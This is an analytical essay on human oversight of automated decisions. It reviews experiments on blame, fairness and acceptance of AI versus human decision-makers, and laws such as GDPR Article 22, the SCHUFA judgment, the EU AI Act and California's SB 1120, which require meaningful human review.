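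Blame seems to depend more on who else could be at fault. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, ran four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. In the scenarios, a two-member team at a bank had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two. They assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person, even when they imagined being the human themselves.

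Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that AI has less freedom to decide for itself. In the experiment that tested this explanation, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. But the slider ran only between the human and the machine, with no option for the bank or the software company, so participants who thought a machine couldn't be responsible had to assign more responsibility to the human. The car experiments used separate scales, so participants could blame the machine less without blaming the human more.

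*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that adding a developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of the human user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI system. An operator may therefore get less blame if the account of an accident mentions the people who built the machine, whom early news reports often leave out.

The law doesn't let a jury blame an AI system. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how people divide blame when they can't assign any to the system. In the study, 199 mock jurors divided fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. They then divided it again among only the first three.

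Three of these jurors initially gave the same answer in one case: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They redistributed the system's 15% quite differently:

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Increased every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Blamed the victim and the user more | 25% | 30% | 45% |

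About 36% of the jurors had blamed the AI system in at least one case. When the system was removed, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user in 73% of the answers that had blamed it. Most of those answers did little more than scale up the other parties' existing shares, although the result resembles a moral crumple zone. The user's share grew by clearly more than that in only 16 of 95 answers (about 17%), and the victim's did in 13. Removing the system can therefore shift extra blame to the victim almost as often as to the user.

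### From ratings to verdicts

Participants in these experiments usually read a few sentences about fictional people. They read as fact that the driver failed to intervene, whereas the two sides in a trial may argue about whether she could have. Spending a few seconds reading that a car drove well for a long time also gives participants little sense of how hard it would be to keep watching it. This could make them too harsh on supervisors. On the other hand, Awad and Levine point out that real reports contain more emotional details, and that commentators and community leaders also influence public opinion.

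People's views on who is to blame can differ from their views on who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. They also cite research in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals. A juror might therefore blame a driver heavily and still want the manufacturer to pay most of the damages.

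Even knowing how people rank the parties by blame is little help in predicting the size of a verdict. Converted into shares of fault, the ratings of 70 and 60 for a supervising driver and her car assign 54% to the driver and 46% to the car or its maker. The Florida jury in the Autopilot case assigned 67% to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which no one could have predicted from these ratings.

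## Surveys and experiments on whether people want a human to decide

An organisation needs people to accept its automated system before anything has gone wrong. Bainbridge assumed that the public would refuse risky systems with no human component. Researchers have since tested similar claims by describing a decision to participants and asking how fair or acceptable they find it when a person, a machine or a combination of the two makes it.

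Wanting a human involved can mean several things. Suppose a public office uses software to assess claims for disability benefit. A claimant may want:

- an official who decides her case, perhaps after reading the software's advice
- an official who can overrule the software before the decision takes effect
- an official to whom she can appeal afterwards
- an official who is merely present, to sign the letter or sit across the desk.

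A nominal operator is present but does not make the decision. The claimant may not realise this, because the letter would carry the same official's name whether or not that official had decided the claim.

Whether people accept a system is also a separate question from whether they should. As the example of the three benefit offices showed, reviewers can reduce mistakes or add to them. Claimants who knew only that an official reviewed every case would have the same reason to accept either kind of reviewer. Waldman and Martin point out in *Governing algorithmic decisions* that writers on algorithmic accountability have mostly proposed procedures and seldom checked whether the public regards the resulting decisions as legitimate. Their criticism is fair, but somebody still has to check whether a procedure that reassures people also protects them.

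### Decisions about jobs, parole and surgery

In December 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 US adults on AI in hiring. Of these, 71% opposed and 7% favoured letting AI make the final decision, while 41% opposed and 28% favoured letting it review job applications.

Many people therefore object to a machine deciding on job applications but not to it ranking them. Ranking can amount to deciding, however, if recruiters seldom open the lowest-ranked applications.

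Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, studied choices with more at stake. In most of their experiments, about 240 people from the United States and Canada read about either a human or a machine making a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make it.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
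| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike, good and bad outcomes combined | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, which succeeds | 3.43 | 2.71 |

Some descriptions favoured the human. In the version where the child died, participants read that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the doctor had plenty. The parole scenario stressed the convict's remorse and the emotional testimony of victims. But Bigman and Gray left such descriptions out of the version where the surgery succeeded, and participants still preferred the doctor.

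They also asked 100 people who should decide about the surgery. Ninety-six chose the doctor, 64 of them with advice from the machine and 32 without it. The other four chose the machine.

The machine was much more popular when participants could compare track records. When 75% of both the doctor's and the machine's decisions had turned out well, 7% of participants chose the machine. When the machine's figure was 95%, 72% chose it. The other 28% preferred the doctor even though about 20 more in every hundred decisions would turn out badly.

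In another version, each participant rated only the doctor or only the machine. Raising the success rate from 75% to 95% made no detectable difference to the ratings, although everyone had read that doctors average 75%. A survey that asks whether machines should make medical decisions, without showing the two success rates side by side, may therefore overstate how firmly the public is opposed.

### Judges and officials

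In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) presented US participants with cases about bail, sentencing and a consumer dispute. Participants thought the procedure was fairer when a human judge ran it than when an AI judge did, a difference the paper calls the *human–AI fairness gap*.

They also varied whether the person concerned got a hearing and whether the judge's decision was understandable. A hearing raised the ratings of both AI and human judges, so participants could see an AI judge who held a hearing as at least as fair as a human judge who didn't. Some people who ask for a human judge may really want a hearing, and assume only a human would give them one.

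The participants' other answers suggested that the gap had more to do with accuracy and thoroughness than with a judge's ability to understand the litigant's point of view. If so, people might accept AI judges if they had good evidence that those judges made fewer mistakes. But this analysis was exploratory, and an experiment on other public decisions gives a reason for doubt.

In an experiment for *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (2023), Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described three tasks to 1,598 people in the United States: deciding where to send police patrols, whom to admit to a school and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four procedures and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

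| Procedure | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| A human analyses every case and decides, with advice from the algorithm | 5.20 |
| A human decides without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| The decision usually follows the algorithm, and a human sometimes does her own analysis | 4.84 |
| The algorithm decides, and no human can overrule it | 4.64 |

Participants preferred decisions made by careful humans using algorithms, partly because they thought these decisions were more accurate. But their views on accuracy explained almost none of their dislike of algorithms deciding alone, so a more accurate algorithm might not reduce that dislike.

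Only about half a point separates the highest-rated procedure from the lowest-rated, and participants rated even the algorithm acting alone above the midpoint of the scale. The sample was unusual, since 63% were men and nearly 80% had a degree. The experiment gives little support to the idea that the public finds fully automated decisions intolerable, at least for these tasks.

People may object more when a machine takes over political choices. In an experiment on policy-making in the European Union, respondents tended to see decisions made by an algorithm alone as illegitimate.

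### How much involvement is enough?

A human who usually follows the algorithm scored 4.84, which isn't statistically significantly different from the 4.89 for a human working without one. So giving a human the power to overrule the algorithm, and saying that she sometimes looks for herself, closed most of the gap between the machine and the human.

Participants also cared how many cases the human analysed. Adding a human who analysed some cases raised the rating by 0.20 points, and having her analyse every case raised it by a further 0.36. Occasional review is therefore enough to avoid the lowest score, but an organisation that wants the highest has a reason to go further.

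Later experiments on courts are less encouraging. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants in total. They compared a human judge, an algorithm, and a human judge who saw the algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Adding the human judge removed the fairness gap, even when she gave the recommendation minimal scrutiny.

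Some participants read that the judge's review was thorough and others that it was brief, according to ACLE (2025), an Amsterdam research centre that hosted a talk on an earlier version of the work. A brief review was enough to close the gap. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

Adding a human judge fully reassured White and conservative participants but only partly reassured Black liberals. In the earlier version, Black participants had also seen less difference between human and robot courts. They may have had less confidence that a human judge would treat people fairly, in which case adding one would reassure them less.

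*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people saw decisions made by a human and an AI system together much as they saw human decisions, and saw decisions by AI alone as less fair. The study had only 264 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference between the human and joint decisions, but its result agrees with the much larger experiments.

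Participants in these experiments learned something about how closely the human examined the cases, which is different from how often she changed a decision. An official who analyses some of the cases herself might overrule the software in a tenth of them or in none. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers tell participants how rarely the human intervenes.

An experiment could easily test whether people care how a human reviewer uses her right to overrule software. One group could read that a judge reviews every recommendation the software makes. A second could also read that she changes one in 100, roughly the rate at which clerks in Polish job centres overrode their software. A third could also learn what share of the software's mistakes she catches. If the second group was as satisfied as the first, her right to overrule the software would satisfy people even if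 she rarely used it. The third group would show whether they care how well she protects them from its mistakes.

These experiments also leave out a common arrangement in which a machine decides and a human hears appeals. People might find that almost as fair as a human decision. It would probably also be cheaper for public offices, because officials would look only at disputed cases, but claimants who didn't know how to appeal wouldn't benefit.

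### A small power to change the result

Participants in the studies above judged decisions about other people. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied people who had to decide whether to use an algorithm themselves.

Their 288 participants used nine facts about each of 20 high-school students to predict how the student had ranked, from 0 to 100, in a maths test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They chose between using their own predictions and using those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 places on average. One group could use the model only if they accepted all its predictions unchanged, and 32% of them chose it. Another group could move each of the model's predictions by up to ten places, and 76% of them chose it. A third group could replace ten of the model's 20 predictions, and 73% of them chose it.

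A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how large the power had to be.

| Largest change allowed to each prediction | Chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 places | 68% | 1.3 places |
| 5 places | 71% | 2.6 places |
| 10 places | 71% | 5.0 places |

When participants were allowed to move a prediction by two places, use of the model rose by 21 percentage points. Allowing them ten places added only three more points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model was off by 17.5 places on average, so a change of two places could make little difference. Even if participants had moved every prediction in the right direction, they could have reduced the average error only to about 15.5 places.

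This suggests that people may accept an automated system if they have a little control over it, perhaps too little to affect the outcome. An employer whose staff distrust a new system could let them adjust its scores slightly and expect much less resistance. The staff might also feel responsible for results they can barely influence, as in the drone experiment described earlier.

Dietvorst and colleagues see this as good news, and it did help the participants in their experiments. The model predicted better than the participants did, so those who could adjust it made smaller errors and earned more, mainly because more of them used it. But the appeal of being able to make small changes doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use the predictions of an earlier participant, who was no expert, if they could modify them. Letting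 people make slight changes could therefore also help a bad system win acceptance.

In a third experiment, people who could adjust the model's predictions had a higher opinion of its performance than people who couldn't. They were also about as satisfied when the adjustments they could make were limited as when they were unlimited. If staff react the same way at work, their satisfaction with their authority is poor evidence that they have enough of it.

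Two features of these experiments limit how far the result applies. Participants knew exactly how far they could move each prediction, whereas an operator may think she has more control than she does. Participants could also adjust the predictions themselves and had at most $5 at stake. A benefit claimant can't adjust her own score, and may care very little that a clerk can move it by 2%.

### When people prefer the machine

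Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also review research in which people thought machines were fairer than humans:

- Students rated university admissions by algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee.
- Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when they saw a picture suggesting that the local force had few Black members.
- Public employees thought an algorithm fairer for simple tasks and a human fairer for complex ones that are hard to quantify.
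- When the consequences were severe, such as a decision to bring criminal charges, participants in one experiment rated algorithms as fairer than humans.

The result on severe consequences can be reconciled with Bigman and Gray's finding that participants objected to machines making life-and-death decisions, because Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine should be allowed to decide at all. Someone can think that a machine would treat people more equally than a prosecutor does and still believe that a machine should not be allowed to send anyone to prison.

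As the result on traffic cameras illustrates, people compare a machine with the particular human they would otherwise face, and they may expect that human to be biased, tired or rude. Someone who trusts her doctor but not her local police could, without contradiction, want a human to make medical decisions and a camera to enforce traffic laws.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They also observe that companies selling algorithmic advice often go to great lengths to present it as purely human. If Logg and colleagues are right, some of these companies are claiming a human role to customers who would have been happy with advice from an algorithm.

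People who prefer a machine may stop preferring it once they see it make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues describe their earlier research, in which most people chose an algorithm over their own predictions when they knew nothing about its performance. After watching it make errors, people were much more likely to choose a human, even if they had also seen that the algorithm's errors were smaller than the human's. A public office might therefore introduce an automated system with little opposition, then face demands for a human after one well-publicised failure. It could quickly satisfy those demands by appointing a reviewer who has little effect.

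### What people do when nobody is driving

Driverless taxis allow a rough comparison between what people say and what they do. In early 2025 the American Automobile Association (AAA) reported that 13% of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, and 61% were afraid to. That April, Waymo was providing over 250,000 paid rides a week in taxis with nobody at the wheel.

These figures don't show that people soon forget their fears. The United States has well over 200 million licensed drivers, so 13% of them is at least 26 million people. Even if a different person took each of those 250,000 rides, the passengers would amount to less than 1% of the people who already said they would trust such a car. To find out whether frightened people change their minds, researchers would have to question the same residents before and after a service opens in their city.

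Experience probably changes some minds, since there is evidence that people are more willing to let computers make a kind of decision if they know that computers already make it. But riding in a driverless taxi doesn't show what a passenger thinks about human control. She may have chosen it because it was cheap or nearby, or to avoid talking to a driver. She may also assume, perhaps wrongly, that a remote employee is watching and could stop the car. Only passengers get to choose, while pedestrians and cyclists share the road with the taxi whether they accept it or not.

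### Is a symbolic human worth having?

One argument for keeping a human is that the human was never there only to correct errors. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote, wrote that legal procedures treat people with respect, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". A claimant who explains her illness to another person may feel taken seriously, even if the decision doesn't change. She also has a named person to question.

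Some of these benefits depend on the official's power to change the decision. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also cite the legal scholar Lon Fuller, who held that a trial or hearing lets the person affected take part in the decision by presenting evidence and arguments. He argued that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys the integrity of the process. By his standard, a hearing before an official who can't change the result isn't a hearing, even if the official listens kindly. An AI judge that responded to arguments might come closer to what Fuller wanted.

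Answerability has a similar weakness. An official who wasn't involved in a decision and doesn't know how the software reached it can say little more than that the software was responsible. Montgomery, writing about hiring, argues that oversight is real only if someone can challenge, override or explain the system. On this view, a person who can only approve is "evidence of process, not accountability". An official who can explain a decision provides a real service even if she can't reverse it.

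The strongest reply is that a symbolic human presence misleads people about how well they are protected. A claimant who believes an official has weighed her case may think an appeal is pointless. If the official only signed the letter, the claimant is worse off than if she had been told that a computer decided. The experiments on judges make this a serious possibility, because participants were satisfied with a brief review.

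Whether a human's symbolic presence is deceptive depends largely on what the people affected know. A clerk could tell a claimant, "The software refused your claim and I can't change that, but I can explain why and help you appeal." This treats the claimant with respect and lets them understand their situation. An office that doesn't want claimants to hear this is probably relying on them to overestimate what the clerk can do.

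An honest description isn't enough if a human has to catch the software's mistakes. *Judges-in-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) concludes that overseeing high-risk decision-support systems is too big a task for the judges who use them, and proposes a different way to involve them in that oversight. Judges have far more independence, legal training and standing to refuse a machine's recommendations than a benefits clerk does. If Banks is right, a public office can't expect a clerk alone to protect claimants from bad software, however much claimants like having her there.

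## Laws that require a human in automated decisions

In the experiments on judges, a brief human review was enough to reassure many participants. Several laws are meant to ensure more than this by requiring a person who can change the result.

### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

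A bank might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. EU regulators tried to prevent this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* notes that such rubber-stamping doesn't exempt a company from Article 22. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds, according to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*.

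The reviewer must also use her power to review the result, according to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*. If she never opens a file, the decision remains automated. But the requirement can't sensibly mean that she must change some results, because the software might be right every time.

Applicants can be worse off with a token reviewer than with none. If a person really decided, the applicant has no right under Article 22 of the GDPR to ask for another human review, because one has already happened. A bank that presents a reviewer's click as a real review therefore deprives the applicant of a right she would have had if the bank had admitted that its software decided.

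The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's top court, considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions, much as Workday later said of its hiring software.

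The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a bank "draws strongly" on the score, even when the bank makes the final decision on the loan. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when SCHUFA's score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

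Under the judgment, therefore, how the bank uses the score matters as well as who signs the refusal. Like Douer and Meyer's measure of causal responsibility, this test can't distinguish careful agreement with the score from rubber-stamping. The court didn't set a threshold for the number of refusals. According to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the court left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

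### The duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act asks whether a person can oversee the system, which is a different question from who made the decision. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The supplier has to design the system so that an overseer can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
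- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support".

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

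Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to make overseers aware of it falls on the supplier, who controls only some of its causes. The supplier can improve the screen and the instructions, but the overseer's employer mostly determines her workload, training and working conditions.

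Laux and Ruschemeier think a supplier shouldn't be able to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act just by printing a warning about automation bias in the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They also read Article 26 as giving employers a share of the duty. The courts have not yet ruled on either reading.

They also identify a way around Article 14. Suppliers can decide for themselves that some systems on the Act's list aren't high-risk, for instance because the software only supports a human assessment. But software that only supports a decision can still sway it. Suppliers of credit-scoring software can't use this exception, because it never covers systems that profile individuals.

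### Britain and California

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Draft guidance from the UK regulator, summarised by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, says that the human must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it.

This resembles the EU guidance, but whether a person made the decision matters less in Britain. Companies there may now fully automate most important decisions, although the rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. When they do, they must tell people, let them contest the result and provide a human on request. A British bank therefore has less reason to pretend that a person refused a loan. However, applicants have to know that they can ask for a human, and many will not.

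California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do so. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

A rule that lists what the reviewer has to consider is easier to enforce than one that requires "meaningful" involvement, because computer records can show whether she opened the patient's history, though not whether she thought about it. The law also sets no minimum time for the review.

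### Thirty seconds for a loan

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing every applicant whose score is below a cut-off. An employee reviews each recommendation and may approve the loan anyway, but she has only 30 seconds per case, which means 840 cases in a seven-hour day. If it takes five minutes to read a file properly, she could read only 84 in that time.

| Rule | What matters | Likely result |
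|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Authority, competence and a thorough assessment | She has no time for a thorough assessment, so the refusal is probably still solely automated |
| SCHUFA judgment | How strongly the bank relies on the score | If nearly every low score leads to refusal, calculating the score is probably an automated decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the software allows effective oversight | The supplier may comply if its screens are clear and the override works |
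| AI Act, Article 26 | Whether the bank gives her competence, training, authority and support | Doubtful, because the bank gives her so little time |
| UK Act | Meaningful human involvement | Probably none, but the bank may automate the decision if it provides the safeguards |
| California's SB 1120 | A qualified professional's review of the patient's case | Doesn't cover loans, but an insurer's doctor could seldom review a medical history in 30 seconds |

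Giving human reviewers more time might not be enough to satisfy the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the SCHUFA judgment that a bank could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

However, 30 seconds is sometimes enough. If the software has read an income of €40,000 as €4,000 and the payslip is on the same screen, the reviewer can correct the mistake in ten seconds. If the applicant's income fell because of parental leave, she may have to read the whole file. A court should therefore ask which mistakes she could catch in the time she had. The bank could also have her properly review the 84 files closest to the cut-off, provided it admitted that software alone had decided the other 756.

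The applicant isn't entitled to the loan just because the review fails one of these tests. The bank can still argue that it needs to automate the decision in order to offer the contract. If that argument succeeds, the bank has to give her meaningful information about the logic involved and a proper review if she asks for one.

### Enforcement so far

Nobody has enforced the AI Act's oversight duties, because they don't apply yet. When they do, a company that breaches them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

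In a GDPR case in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had made these decisions, and a lower court had believed it. The appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023, and Hamburg's fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025. Both companies had automatically refused credit card applications and then failed to explain the refusals properly. The fines were for poor explanations, so they are weak evidence of how regulators would treat a company that faked a human review.

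Such a company would be hard to catch. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. One bad decision also rarely proves automation bias, so they expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could check the times recorded for many decisions. An applicant who receives only a refusal letter cannot see those records. The allegations about Cigna's doctors became public only because reporters obtained internal documents.

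### Green's objection

Enforcing these rules more strictly would help only if capable reviewers can protect people. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that they mostly can't. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input. These counts don't measure how common each approach is worldwide, because ten of the documents concern particular American risk-scoring tools.

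He cites evidence against each approach. Police in London believed that matches from a facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. American judges often overrule risk scores, but mainly to detain people whom the software would release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

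The racial difference is good evidence that discretion can do harm. Higher detention rates are weaker evidence, because a judge may have had good reasons that the score didn't account for. Green also mentions, as an exception, that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence justifies doubting a reviewer's usefulness until somebody has checked it, but it doesn't show that reviewers never help.

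Green's second objection is that requiring a human can make a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld defendant Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence.

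The reviewer can then take the blame when the system fails. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies that supplied the technology and the city's police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, so about one match in 25 would be right. That might justify further inquiries but not an arrest. Green agrees that the investigators should have done more, but places more of the responsibility on the people who chose the system.

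He proposes that a public agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it:

1. The agency explains in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and shows by experiment that people can oversee it. It tests members of the public first and then the staff who would do the job.
2. The public or an elected body reviews this evidence and has to approve the algorithm before the agency can use it.

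The agency would also have to keep monitoring its staff. It couldn't rely on reviewers as a safeguard if the tests showed that they couldn't catch the mistakes. Green would still allow a reliable algorithm to make simple, rule-based decisions largely by itself.

After a failure, this would shift attention from whether a clerk was concentrating to why the agency adopted the algorithm. But the tests would be expensive for a small office, and a short experiment can't reproduce months of routine work. Rejecting a flawed algorithm may also leave decisions to people who make even more mistakes, so the agency should test those people too.

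### Nine reasons for a human

Lawmakers often don't say what the human is for, although each of the nine roles that Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify needs a different design. They warn against assuming that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. Applied to the bank, their list might look like this:

| Role | Purpose | What the employee would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias | Time, independent information and the power to change the result |
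| Resilience | Stop the system or take over if it fails | A working off switch and another way to process applications |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Access to the real reasons for the score |
| Dignitary | Treat the applicant with respect | Time to listen |
| Accountability | Answer for mistakes | Enough control to make this fair |
| Stand-in | Show that a human was involved | Little more than her presence |
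| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to be slow |
| Warm body | Preserve a job | A salary |
| Interface | Help applicants use the system | Knowledge of how it works |

Some of these needs conflict. An employee who is there to slow the process down can't also meet a 30-second target. One who has to answer for every mistake may be afraid to overrule the software and so catch fewer errors. If a law requires only "a human", the bank can choose the cheapest role on the list, probably the stand-in.

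### Making the duty testable

Defenders of human oversight can reply that a vague duty should be replaced with a better one. Gaube and colleagues, whose co-authors include Laux, would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also offer a template for recording who monitors what and how those people can intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has published a checklist for assessing whether human intervention can work in practice. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends the checklist to companies.

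A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has an override button, but must test her to find out whether she uses it well. The regulator could plant errors in her queue, as in the benefit-office example. If she corrected 60 of 100 wrong incomes when given five minutes per case but only 10 when given 30 seconds, the bank would struggle to call the faster review effective. The regulator would also need to include correct refusals to see how many she wrongly reversed.

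This works for factual errors. Her judgement about who will repay is much harder to test, because the bank can't find out whether the people she refuses would have repaid.

Fairness is even harder to judge. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, the supplier of hiring software counts its results as fair if the selection rate for each group is at least 80% of the highest rate. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the supplier's test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably decide that the process was fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. Because there is no agreed right answer, a regulator can't mark the overseer's decision as correct or incorrect.

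Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard". They doubt that lawmakers will require this for every high-risk system, because of the cost, and suggest a checklist based on current research instead. Green's proposal would make testing mandatory for government algorithms that rely on human review. An agency couldn't start using one until tests had shown that the reviewers could do their job.
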